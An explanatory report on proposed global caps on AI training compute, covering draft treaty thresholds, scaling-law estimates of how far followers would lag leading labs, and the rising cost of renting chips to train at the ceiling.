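# Whether late-entrant states and firms could catch up under a global compute cap

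## What a compute cap limits and who would be catching up

A global compute cap is a proposed international rule that would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers who fear that very capable AI systems could escape human control have been drafting treaties around such a rule since 2023. No such cap is in force, and according to the most detailed draft, written in 2025, governments did not yet have the political will for one.

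A cap would also affect the distribution of power. A few American companies train the strongest models, Chinese companies are some distance behind, and most states have no comparable developer. Under a common limit, those behind might catch up, since computing chips get cheaper and the leading companies could no longer pull away by building ever larger models. Or the leading companies might keep their advantage through better methods and data, more experienced researchers, and the models they trained before the limit took effect. In what follows, a leader is a state or firm at the frontier of capability when the cap begins, and a follower is one behind that frontier. A late entrant is a follower that begins serious work late.

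### Training compute and why drafters chose it

Current AI models consist of a very large number of numerical parameters. During training, computers adjust these parameters a little at a time while working through text, images or practice problems. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer uses to train it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten.

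A training run's compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Running constantly at full rated speed, sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in two years. Real runs are much slower. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that developers get 15 to 35 per cent of the rated speed in the main phase of training.

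That main phase is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses. The computation used to run the finished model is called inference compute.

The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do rather than the computation used to train them. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, explains that nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins. Training compute also roughly tracks capability, because models have tended to improve in a regular way as it grows, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Outsiders can check it because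 large runs need thousands of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), borrows an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

Compute only loosely determines capability, though. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner data can train a stronger model with fewer FLOP. Researchers know less about how much a model gains from post-training, or from computing for longer when it answers a question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on pre-training but acknowledges that international coordination might one day have to turn to post-training and inference.

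### The thresholds in the two main drafts

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the earlier of the two drafts, which Miotti (2023) published in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would have states ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Developers between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as information security rules and outside audits. Nothing would change below 10^21 FLOP, a range that *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) describes as the majority of AI development. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, with the expectation that it would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

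*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either country could refuse, so a follower in a third country would need the consent of both leading states to train any significant model. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be free of oversight. The agreement would also restrict some AI research, which a later section covers.

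The two drafts differ on grandfathered models, which are models trained above the cap before it took effect that remain in lawful use. Miotti's text would allow none, at least on paper, because it would prohibit possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. MIRI's would let people keep using models from before the agreement, however large. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025 and see no feasible way to stop people from running them, since developers have released many for anyone to download.

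The drafts also define the unit slightly differently. Miotti's defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, whereas MIRI's uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used. Much current training runs at 16-bit or lower precision, so negotiators would have to agree on a definition before "10^24 FLOP" meant the same thing to everyone.

Set beside actual models and existing laws, the proposed levels look like this:

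| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies at that level |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | Safeguards begin in Miotti's draft |
| 10^22 | Reporting and approval begin in MIRI's agreement |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training begins in MIRI's agreement |
| 10^24 | Ban on training begins in both drafts |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model free to download |
| 10^25 | Extra duties begin under the EU's AI Act |
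| 10^26 | Reporting duties began under President Biden's 2023 executive order |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, the largest known training run |

The European and American rules in the table impose duties on large models but do not ban any. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used 500 times as much compute as the proposed ceiling would allow. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI development. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 500 corresponds to nearly four years of growth. The true gap may be wider, because developers seldom publish their compute figures and there may have been larger runs that are not on record.

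MIRI deliberately set its ceiling low because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, a situation it compares to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The team also expected a year or two to pass before any agreement took effect, during which better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more potent. Other proposals set higher limits. Scholefield and colleagues report that the campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold of 10^25, and that a draft by Tolga Bilge would ban everything above 2.5 × 10^25 while reserving the range from 10^23 upwards for a joint international laboratory. These limits differ in kind as well as height, and the kind matters for catching up. With a ceiling at 10^24, leaders and followers alike would train new models far smaller than the ones the leaders already run.

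### What stays outside the limit

Both drafts apply their ceiling to each training run or model and set no quota on the number of permitted runs. The run that produces a released model is a small part of a developer's compute. Most of the rest is experiment compute, which includes trial runs at various scales, tests of new ideas, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares over roughly the following year were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide margins of error, and measure dollars rather than FLOP. Still, a cap on the final run would probably do little by itself to narrow the gap between developers in their other compute.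 OpenAI's research compute budget was $5 billion, against $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai.

Experiments pay off in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance a given amount of training compute yields. When a developer finds a better way to arrange a model or to order its training data, the same FLOP go further. Researchers put the two quantities together in a measure called effective compute:

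effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for two years after a cap began, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the starting date's standards, though inspectors would still record 10^24. A cap therefore limits physical compute, but algorithmic efficiency can keep improving unless the parties restrict research too.

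Algorithms improve over time, and so does the price-performance of chips, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Together, these two kinds of progress have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, for leaders as well as followers. Followers gain from the access effect, but without a cap, the performance effect also moves leaders forward.

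A limit on training FLOP also does not redistribute researchers or training data, and it does not restrict inference. At a conference in June 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the laboratory with the most compute would eventually win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. He based much of his case on demand, arguing that the world would not have enough computing power for everyone who wanted to use AI agents. A training cap would not weaken that part of the argument, because serving users is inference.

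### Leaders, followers and late entrants

The leading group here is five American laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity each used at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind could well have used more than OpenAI. OpenAI's case gives a rough sense of what this capacity would mean under a cap. It devoted about half its compute to research and training in 2025. If that half of its year-end fleet ran at 30 per cent of rated speed, it could do the computation for about twenty 10^24 FLOP runs every day.

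Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, are the nearest followers. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the United States, an estimate that later sections test. China would help run MIRI's proposed agreement, although its companies train with far less compute than their American rivals.

The next group is the middle powers, states with money, universities and some AI industry but no frontier laboratory. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, American developers account for over half of known large-scale models and Chinese developers for a quarter. The European Union has produced 45 and the United Kingdom 41. These counts show who takes part in large-scale training but are a weak guide to how good the models are.

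Firms are a separate group of followers, since a company can be behind in a country that leads. Some started late, others have little compute, and many have both problems. A new firm in California can hire people from nearby laboratories, which a ministry in a middle power cannot easily do. But the ministry may be able to buy chips with public funds when the firm cannot persuade investors to pay for them.

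### Three meanings of catching up

Whether any of these followers could catch up depends on what one asks them to match.

The least demanding standard for catching up is that a follower can pay for and obtain the chips, electricity and staff for one training run of the largest permitted size. How hard this is depends mostly on where the cap is set. MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so MiniMax's yearly research compute budget would cover more than a hundred. At the same prices, a run at 10^26 FLOP would cost around a hundred million dollars, which a rich state could still afford but most young companies could not.

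Matching the best model anyone can train under the cap is harder. Leader and follower now use the same training compute, so their models differ because of algorithmic efficiency and data. Suppose the leader's methods are three times as efficient. The follower's run at 10^24 FLOP then yields what the leader could get from about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and if efficiency triples every year, the follower is a year behind. This lag is the number of months before a follower's best model matches what the leader's best model could do. A large budget for experiments helps a leader keep finding better methods, but followers can skip many of those experiments by learning what has already worked elsewhere, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

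The most demanding standard for catching up is matching everything a leader can do, including what it can do with older models and more chips. Under MIRI's agreement, a company could keep using a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and refine it with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, while a newcomer could train nothing above 10^24 FLOP. The newcomer might match every new model and still offer customers less than a rival running an old one. Miotti's draft would remove that advantage by outlawing the old models. Neither draft would equalise the number of chips, and a developer with a million chips can run many more copies of the same model, or run each copy far longer on a problem, than a developer with ten thousand.

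## How a ceiling changes the gap between leaders and followers

How much of this gap a cap would close depends on how money becomes computation and how computation becomes a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions. A developer's investment i, in dollars, buys a compute budget b, in FLOP. The function f_h gives the exchange rate, which depends on hardware. The compute budget then yields a model with performance p, and the function f_a gives the performance that current algorithms can get out of that budget. Together:

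p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts text. Pilz and colleagues use "capability" for the real-world problems a model can solve. Capabilities are harder to measure and sometimes appear abruptly as performance rises.

### Leaders and followers without a cap

As chips and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment (the access effect), and a given investment yields more performance (the performance effect). Both effects come from the same improvements, so followers cannot benefit from the access effect without leaders benefiting from the performance effect.

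OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. But by 2023, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 at a reported cost of up to $100 million.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a budget that stays constant from year to year. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can train one first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor can train models well beyond what the other two can, and the order of the three has not changed.

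Investment in AI training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest developers, which widened their lead further. Leaders also increasingly keep their best methods to themselves.

The main exception in the model is a performance ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from improving it further. Followers catch up because the cost of matching it keeps falling. A compute cap also imposes a ceiling, but on compute rather than performance.

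### What changes at the ceiling

Under a cap of B FLOP, a developer can use its full compute budget only while that budget is below B. Performance becomes

p = f_a(min(B, f_h(i)))

where min means the smaller of the two quantities. A leader that could afford a larger run now gets nothing from the extra money, at least in that run. Cheaper chips do not improve its new models either, since it already trains at the limit. They do help a follower that is still below B. For hardware, then, the cap switches off the performance effect for anyone at the ceiling and leaves the access effect in place.

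A compute cap limits developers to the same FLOP, but their performance can still differ because algorithmic efficiency (f_a) can keep rising. Whoever finds better methods first benefits first. Digit-reading software, by contrast, stopped improving because there was almost nothing left to improve.

The gap between a leader's best model and a follower's best model therefore has three parts. Write f_L for the leader's algorithms, f_F for the follower's, b for the follower's compute budget, and p_old for the performance of the leader's best model from before the cap. Then:

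gap = [f_F(B) − f_F(b)] + [f_L(B) − f_F(B)] + [p_old − f_L(B)]

The first bracket is what the follower loses by having too little money to train at the ceiling. It disappears once the follower can afford a run of B FLOP. The second is the difference that remains when both train at the ceiling with unequal algorithms. The third is the leader's advantage from its grandfathered models, which disappears if the treaty bans those models or once new models overtake them.

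The height of the ceiling determines whether the gap comes mainly from the cost of a training run or from the larger models that leaders trained before the cap. At 10^24 FLOP, any serious company could afford a run at the limit, so cost would add almost nothing to the gap, but the old models would have used far more compute than any new one. At 10^26 FLOP, many followers could not pay for a run at the limit, and the old models would be much closer in size to the new ones.

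### Diminishing returns to compute

Differences in compute or algorithms would matter less if each further improvement added less performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns do diminish in this way, and concludes that "meek" models, those trained on a small, fixed budget, will eventually perform nearly as well as the best.

They measure performance by loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Loss is the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For a model that divides its compute well between size and data, they use this scaling law:

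L = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor because human text is partly unpredictable, so no model could guess every word. Training can reduce only the first term, which is the loss above the floor. Multiplying compute by ten cuts that term by about 30 per cent, and halving the term takes nearly ninety times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000 for a training run. One spends $1,000 every year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves to give 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the other's grows about fourteenfold.

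At first the big spender pulls ahead. Its loss then gets close enough to the floor that further compute does little, while the other developer still has plenty of room to improve. The difference in loss is greatest after

t* = ln[ ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a) ] / (α ln g_i)

years, where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment, and α is the exponent 0.155. The paper calls this the inflection time, though it is really the peak of the curve. With the growth rates above it comes to 3.3 years. The starting budget does not appear in the formula, so a developer stuck at a million dollars would wait just as long for the gap to peak as one stuck at a thousand. The exponent matters a great deal: with an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after roughly a decade.

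The data behind this theory are thin. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models available for 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, had converged quickly. But a model that is cheap to use may still come from a leading developer and depend on very expensive research. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the result was inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing.

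The theory assumes no cap, and the leader's compute advantage grows forever. Under a binding cap, growth in investment and hardware no longer adds to the leader's advantage, which leaves the difference in algorithms.

### A worked example at 10^24 FLOP

The scaling law gives a rough size for each of the three parts. In this example, the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, and the follower can afford only a tenth of that. The leader's algorithms are three times as efficient as the follower's. The leader also has an old model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. For simplicity, the example assumes that the old model's training methods were no better than the follower's current ones.

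| Model | Effective compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, on its own budget | 10^23 | 0.29 |
| Follower, at the ceiling | 10^24 | 0.20 |
| Leader, at the ceiling | 3 × 10^24 | 0.17 |
| Leader's old model | 5 × 10^26 | 0.08 |

The total gap in loss is 0.21, of which unequal budgets account for 0.09, unequal algorithms for 0.03 and the leader's old model for 0.09. On these numbers, letting the follower train at the ceiling would lower its loss nearly twice as much as giving it the leader's algorithms without raising its budget. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, new models the leader trained at the ceiling would match its old model in a little under five years, and the follower's new models would match it a year later.

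These figures are only as accurate as the scaling law, which describes the main phase of training but not post-training. A recent model's compute total may include a good deal of post-training, and if it does, the old model's loss would be higher than 0.08.

The threefold difference in algorithms is also an assumption, and the evidence is consistent with a wide range of values. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of training compute on MMLU-Pro scores from the effects of release date, developer and individual model. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, but in those years leaders could keep buying more of it. A cap would equalise compute and leave only the other factors to separate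 new models, so followers could still lag behind.

Those other factors can be large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a group of small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. A 60-fold advantage at the ceiling would cut the loss above the floor from 0.20 to 0.11, a gap about as large as the one from the old model. However, the biggest differences appeared among smaller models, and the estimates include the benefits of good data and strong teacher models as well as good algorithms. Even within one company, efficiency differed 41-fold between models near the top and bottom of the range.

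The estimates for the frontier companies are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of the small developers, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have no advantage. The compute figures for the largest proprietary models are unofficial estimates, although the main results held when Mertens and colleagues left those models out.

### A constant delay

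Followers might never match the leader's current algorithms but might reliably learn its older ones. Suppose both train at the ceiling, B, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, and the follower uses the leader's methods from d years earlier. After t years, the leader's effective compute is B × g^t and the follower's is B × g^(t−d). The ratio between them is g^d, which does not change over time. If efficiency triples every year and the delay is one year, the leader always has three times the follower's effective compute.

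The gap in loss behaves differently. It equals

1070 × B^−0.155 × g^(−0.155t) × (g^(0.155d) − 1)

and the third factor shrinks as t grows. In the worked example the follower starts 0.032 behind the leader's new models. After five years it is 0.014 behind, and after ten years 0.006. The difference halves about every four years, even though the follower is still exactly one year late. Someone who tracked loss would report that the follower had nearly caught up, while someone who tracked the lag in months would report no change at all.

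The ratio stays constant only if the delay and the pace of progress do too. If algorithmic progress slowed under a cap, a follower one year behind would trail by less than a factor of three. If the leader's methods improved faster than the follower's, the ratio would grow, and the formula for the peak would apply again, with research in place of investment. For example, if both start at 10^24 FLOP and the leader's efficiency then triples each year while the follower's doubles, the gap in loss widens for a little over seven years before it starts to close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument that when leaders keep methods secret, followers still converge in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but this can take a very long time.

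### Whether a small gap in loss matters

People buy models for what they can do, so we need to link loss to capability. Gundlach and colleagues do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. As loss falls, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. The gap between a large and a small model's scores therefore opens and later closes. When the researchers required several correct answers in a row, the large model kept its advantage for longer.

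Gundlach and colleagues also ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. By their formula, the observer would need about 80 tokens to tell the leader from the follower in the example, and about 460 ten years later. They see this increase as a sign of convergence. But 460 tokens is only about a page, and a model that is detectably worse on every page may be noticeably worse on a long project.

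Gundlach and colleagues are themselves uncertain whether their conclusions would hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Their law describes how well a model learns a fixed body of human text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Synthetic data is text or other material generated by other models. Both methods can teach skills that are rare or absent in human text, and the reservation is serious because developers now routinely use both to build their best models. Even on ordinary text, average loss can hide differences in skill. A model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the tokens that depend on them, but there are so few of these tokens that they have little effect on the average.

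Small differences in accuracy add up most clearly in long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. A model with 99 per cent accuracy reaches that point at 69 steps and one with 99.9 per cent accuracy at 693, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

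*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which gives this formula, tested it with a deliberately easy task. Models received a list pairing common words with numbers, then had to keep a running total as words from the list were named one per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Unlike in the formula, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that had already made mistakes became more likely to make others. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn when it had to answer directly, whereas R1, the version of it that reasons first, completed more than 100. Increasing a model's size is therefore only one way to help it complete longer tasks, and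 a follower that cannot train a larger model may still gain a great deal from better post-training.

Three of Fogelson's co-authors wrote the earlier *Meek Models* paper. Fogelson and colleagues narrow its claim, showing that whether followers converge with leaders depends on the measure. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100 per cent on a benchmark, developers converge on it even when one of them has exponentially more compute. If it has no limit, they converge only when the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A cap with a constant delay makes convergence easier because the ratio of effective compute stops growing. Developers then converge on a steadily growing measure if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of compute. If it grows in step with the logarithm, the gap stays constant, and if it grows faster, the gap widens.

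One important measure with no upper limit is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that it follows a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. They checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not much in method. A single slope fitted both families well, though the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models and many of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the evidence as decisive.

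If they are right, a follower with a constant delay never gets proportionally closer, but the size of its disadvantage is much less clear. In the trends that Fogelson and colleagues use, time horizons double every seven months while effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, so the time horizon grows roughly as the square root of effective compute. On that basis, threefold better algorithms mean a time horizon about 1.7 times as long, and the old model in the example could handle tasks about 20 times as long as the follower's model could at the ceiling. But if the horizon depends only on errors per step, and errors fall in line with loss, the two figures are 1.2 and 2.6. The historical trend probably includes gains from post-training and longer reasoning that this second calculation leaves out.

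Other evidence suggests that converging benchmark scores can hide a remaining gap in capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single capability scale. The best models approach the maximum score on individual benchmarks within months or years, but on the combined scale they kept improving at a steady rate. A model's position on the scale also predicted the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well. Two models that both score 99 per cent on an old test may therefore perform very differently on harder work. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue, and it fits some benchmarks poorly.

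The limited measure is the right one for some users. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, while the other wants to give the AI the longest project possible. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between leader and follower, but the second will keep noticing the gap.

Contests between rivals are even harder for a follower. In board games such as Hex and Connect Four, playing strength has grown as a power of training compute, and a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A constant ratio of effective compute therefore gives a constant chance of winning. If strength grew in direct proportion to compute, a leader that kept a threefold advantage would win three games out of four throughout the cap. The gap does close against a fixed opponent.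 Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program adds little for someone who only wants to beat people. Pilz and colleagues name financial trading and lawsuits as fields where a slight edge over a rival can bring most of the reward. Gundlach and colleagues point out that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play, but perfect play is hard to define in a market or a courtroom.

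## What it costs to reach the ceiling as chips get cheaper

How many followers would be too poor to train at the ceiling depends on the price of one run, which Denain and Wu calculate like this:

cost = training compute ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

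### The price of one run

At 25 per cent utilisation, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, an H100 performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 1.12 million chip-hours. An H100 rented for nearly $3 an hour in August 2026, according to Silicon Data figures in the Taiwanese news report *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (聯合新聞網, 2026). At that price, the run costs about $3.4 million.

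Some customers pay less than $3 an hour and others pay more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius announced a price of $4.50 from October for customers who rent without a long commitment. In the table below, the low estimate combines the $2.35 rent with 35 per cent utilisation, and the high estimate combines $4.50 with 15 per cent.

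| Ceiling (FLOP) | Low estimate | At $3 and 25% | High estimate | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.9 million | $3.4 million | $8.4 million | 520 |
| 10^25 | $19 million | $34 million | $84 million | 5,200 |
| 10^26 | $190 million | $340 million | $840 million | 52,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | $940 million | $1.7 billion | $4.2 billion | 260,000 |

The middle figure for 10^24 is more than three times MIRI's estimate of around a million dollars, mostly because rents have risen. At October 2025 rents and 35 per cent utilisation, the same formula gives $1.4 million. At either price, almost any state, a university with a good grant or a young company with a first round of investment could pay for a run at the ceiling in the two main drafts. MiniMax's yearly research compute budget of $141 million would cover about forty runs at the middle figure.

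At 10^26 FLOP, the same budget would not cover one run, and neither would Z.ai's $216 million. The leading developers could easily afford it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a run at 10^26 would cost about three days of that spending. The cost of a run at the cap therefore keeps out few serious developers if the cap is below about 10^25, but it keeps out most firms that are not already large if the cap is 10^26 or higher.

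The formula leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts. It also understates the cost of reinforcement learning, because chips work far below their rated speed while generating the model's attempts, which takes up much of their time. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At 10 per cent, the 10^23 FLOP of post-training that MIRI's agreement allows would cost about $840,000, a quarter of the cost of a pre-training run with ten times the compute.

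### How long a follower would have to wait

A follower priced out today could wait for chips to improve. If a run at the ceiling costs more than the follower can spend by some factor, which we can call the gap, and a dollar buys g times as much computation each year, the wait in years is

T = ln(gap) / ln(g)

The best recent measurement of g comes from Epoch AI, which divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Since 2023, the average dollar has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The longer record is similar, since Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, or roughly 1.5 times a year. Other work uses slower rates, such as the 1.4 in Gundlach and colleagues.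 *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), a set of scenarios by a researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, assumes 1.25 from now on, or 1.10 if the current shortage of memory chips lasts.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Years to close a tenfold gap | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 (Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025) | 5.8 | 11.5 |
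| 1.4 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| 1.25 (Matsuoka, main case) | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 1.10 (Matsuoka, lasting shortage) | 24 | 48 |

A company that can spend $34 million on a training run when the ceiling is 10^26 has a tenfold gap to close. If its budget stays fixed and compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, it would reach the ceiling in roughly six to nine years. Few investors would wait that long. If the company also raised its budget by half every year, and compute per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4, its compute would grow 2.1-fold a year and it would reach the ceiling in about three years. Without a cap, it would never catch up with the frontier at that rate, because frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year.

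Growth can also stay well below the average for long periods. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A follower that began waiting for cheaper chips at the start of 2023 would have seen almost no benefit for a year and a half.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Epoch AI's series uses purchase prices and stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't show the recent rise in rents that a follower renting its chips would face. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. The typical price had fallen to $1.70 by October 2025, but it was back up to $2.35 by March 2026. That increase cancelled about a year of progress at a growth rate of 1.4 times a year.

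Prices kept rising after that, though trackers disagree about how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* quotes data from Ornn showing rents up since January by 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. Silicon Data's figures for August put the H100's rise nearer 50 per cent and the B200's at only about 15 per cent. The two sets of figures cover different months, which may explain part of the difference. Both show that the H100, an older chip, became more expensive to rent after newer and better chips had gone on sale, contrary to the assumption in the waiting-time formula.

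SemiAnalysis attributes much of the increase to demand from coding agents and from programs that generate images and video. These uses are inference, so a training cap would not cover them. The cap might free some chips that leaders would otherwise have used for very large training runs, but leaders could just as well use them for experiments or for serving customers.

The other cause is memory. An AI chip needs very fast memory next to its processor. Epoch AI estimates that this memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of the chips' components by the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. The three main suppliers moved production towards memory for AI, and ordinary memory became scarce too. Its contract prices rose by around 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the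 parts, and that some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. In June 2026, American industries including carmakers, retailers and makers of medical devices asked the government for help with the shortage, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

Matsuoka expects little new production capacity before 2027 or 2028, and SK hynix's management, one of the three suppliers, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. His growth rates of 1.25 and 1.10 are scenario assumptions rather than measurements. But if the 1.10 rate proved right, waiting for cheaper chips would be impractical for anyone with a tenfold gap to close.

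A follower may also have trouble finding chips at any price. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked had none left. Most large providers want a contract of at least a year. Renting the 520 chips in the table's first row for a year at $3 an hour each would cost nearly $14 million, about four times the cost of the run. The follower could use the nine months left after the run for experiments, but it would have to commit the money first.

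### What leaders pay

Leaders own many of the chips they use. On Matsuoka's assumptions about electricity and operating costs, an H100 that is already paid for costs its owner about 32 cents an hour to run. A run at 10^26 FLOP would then cost the owner about $36 million in cash, compared with $340 million for a follower renting at $3 an hour.

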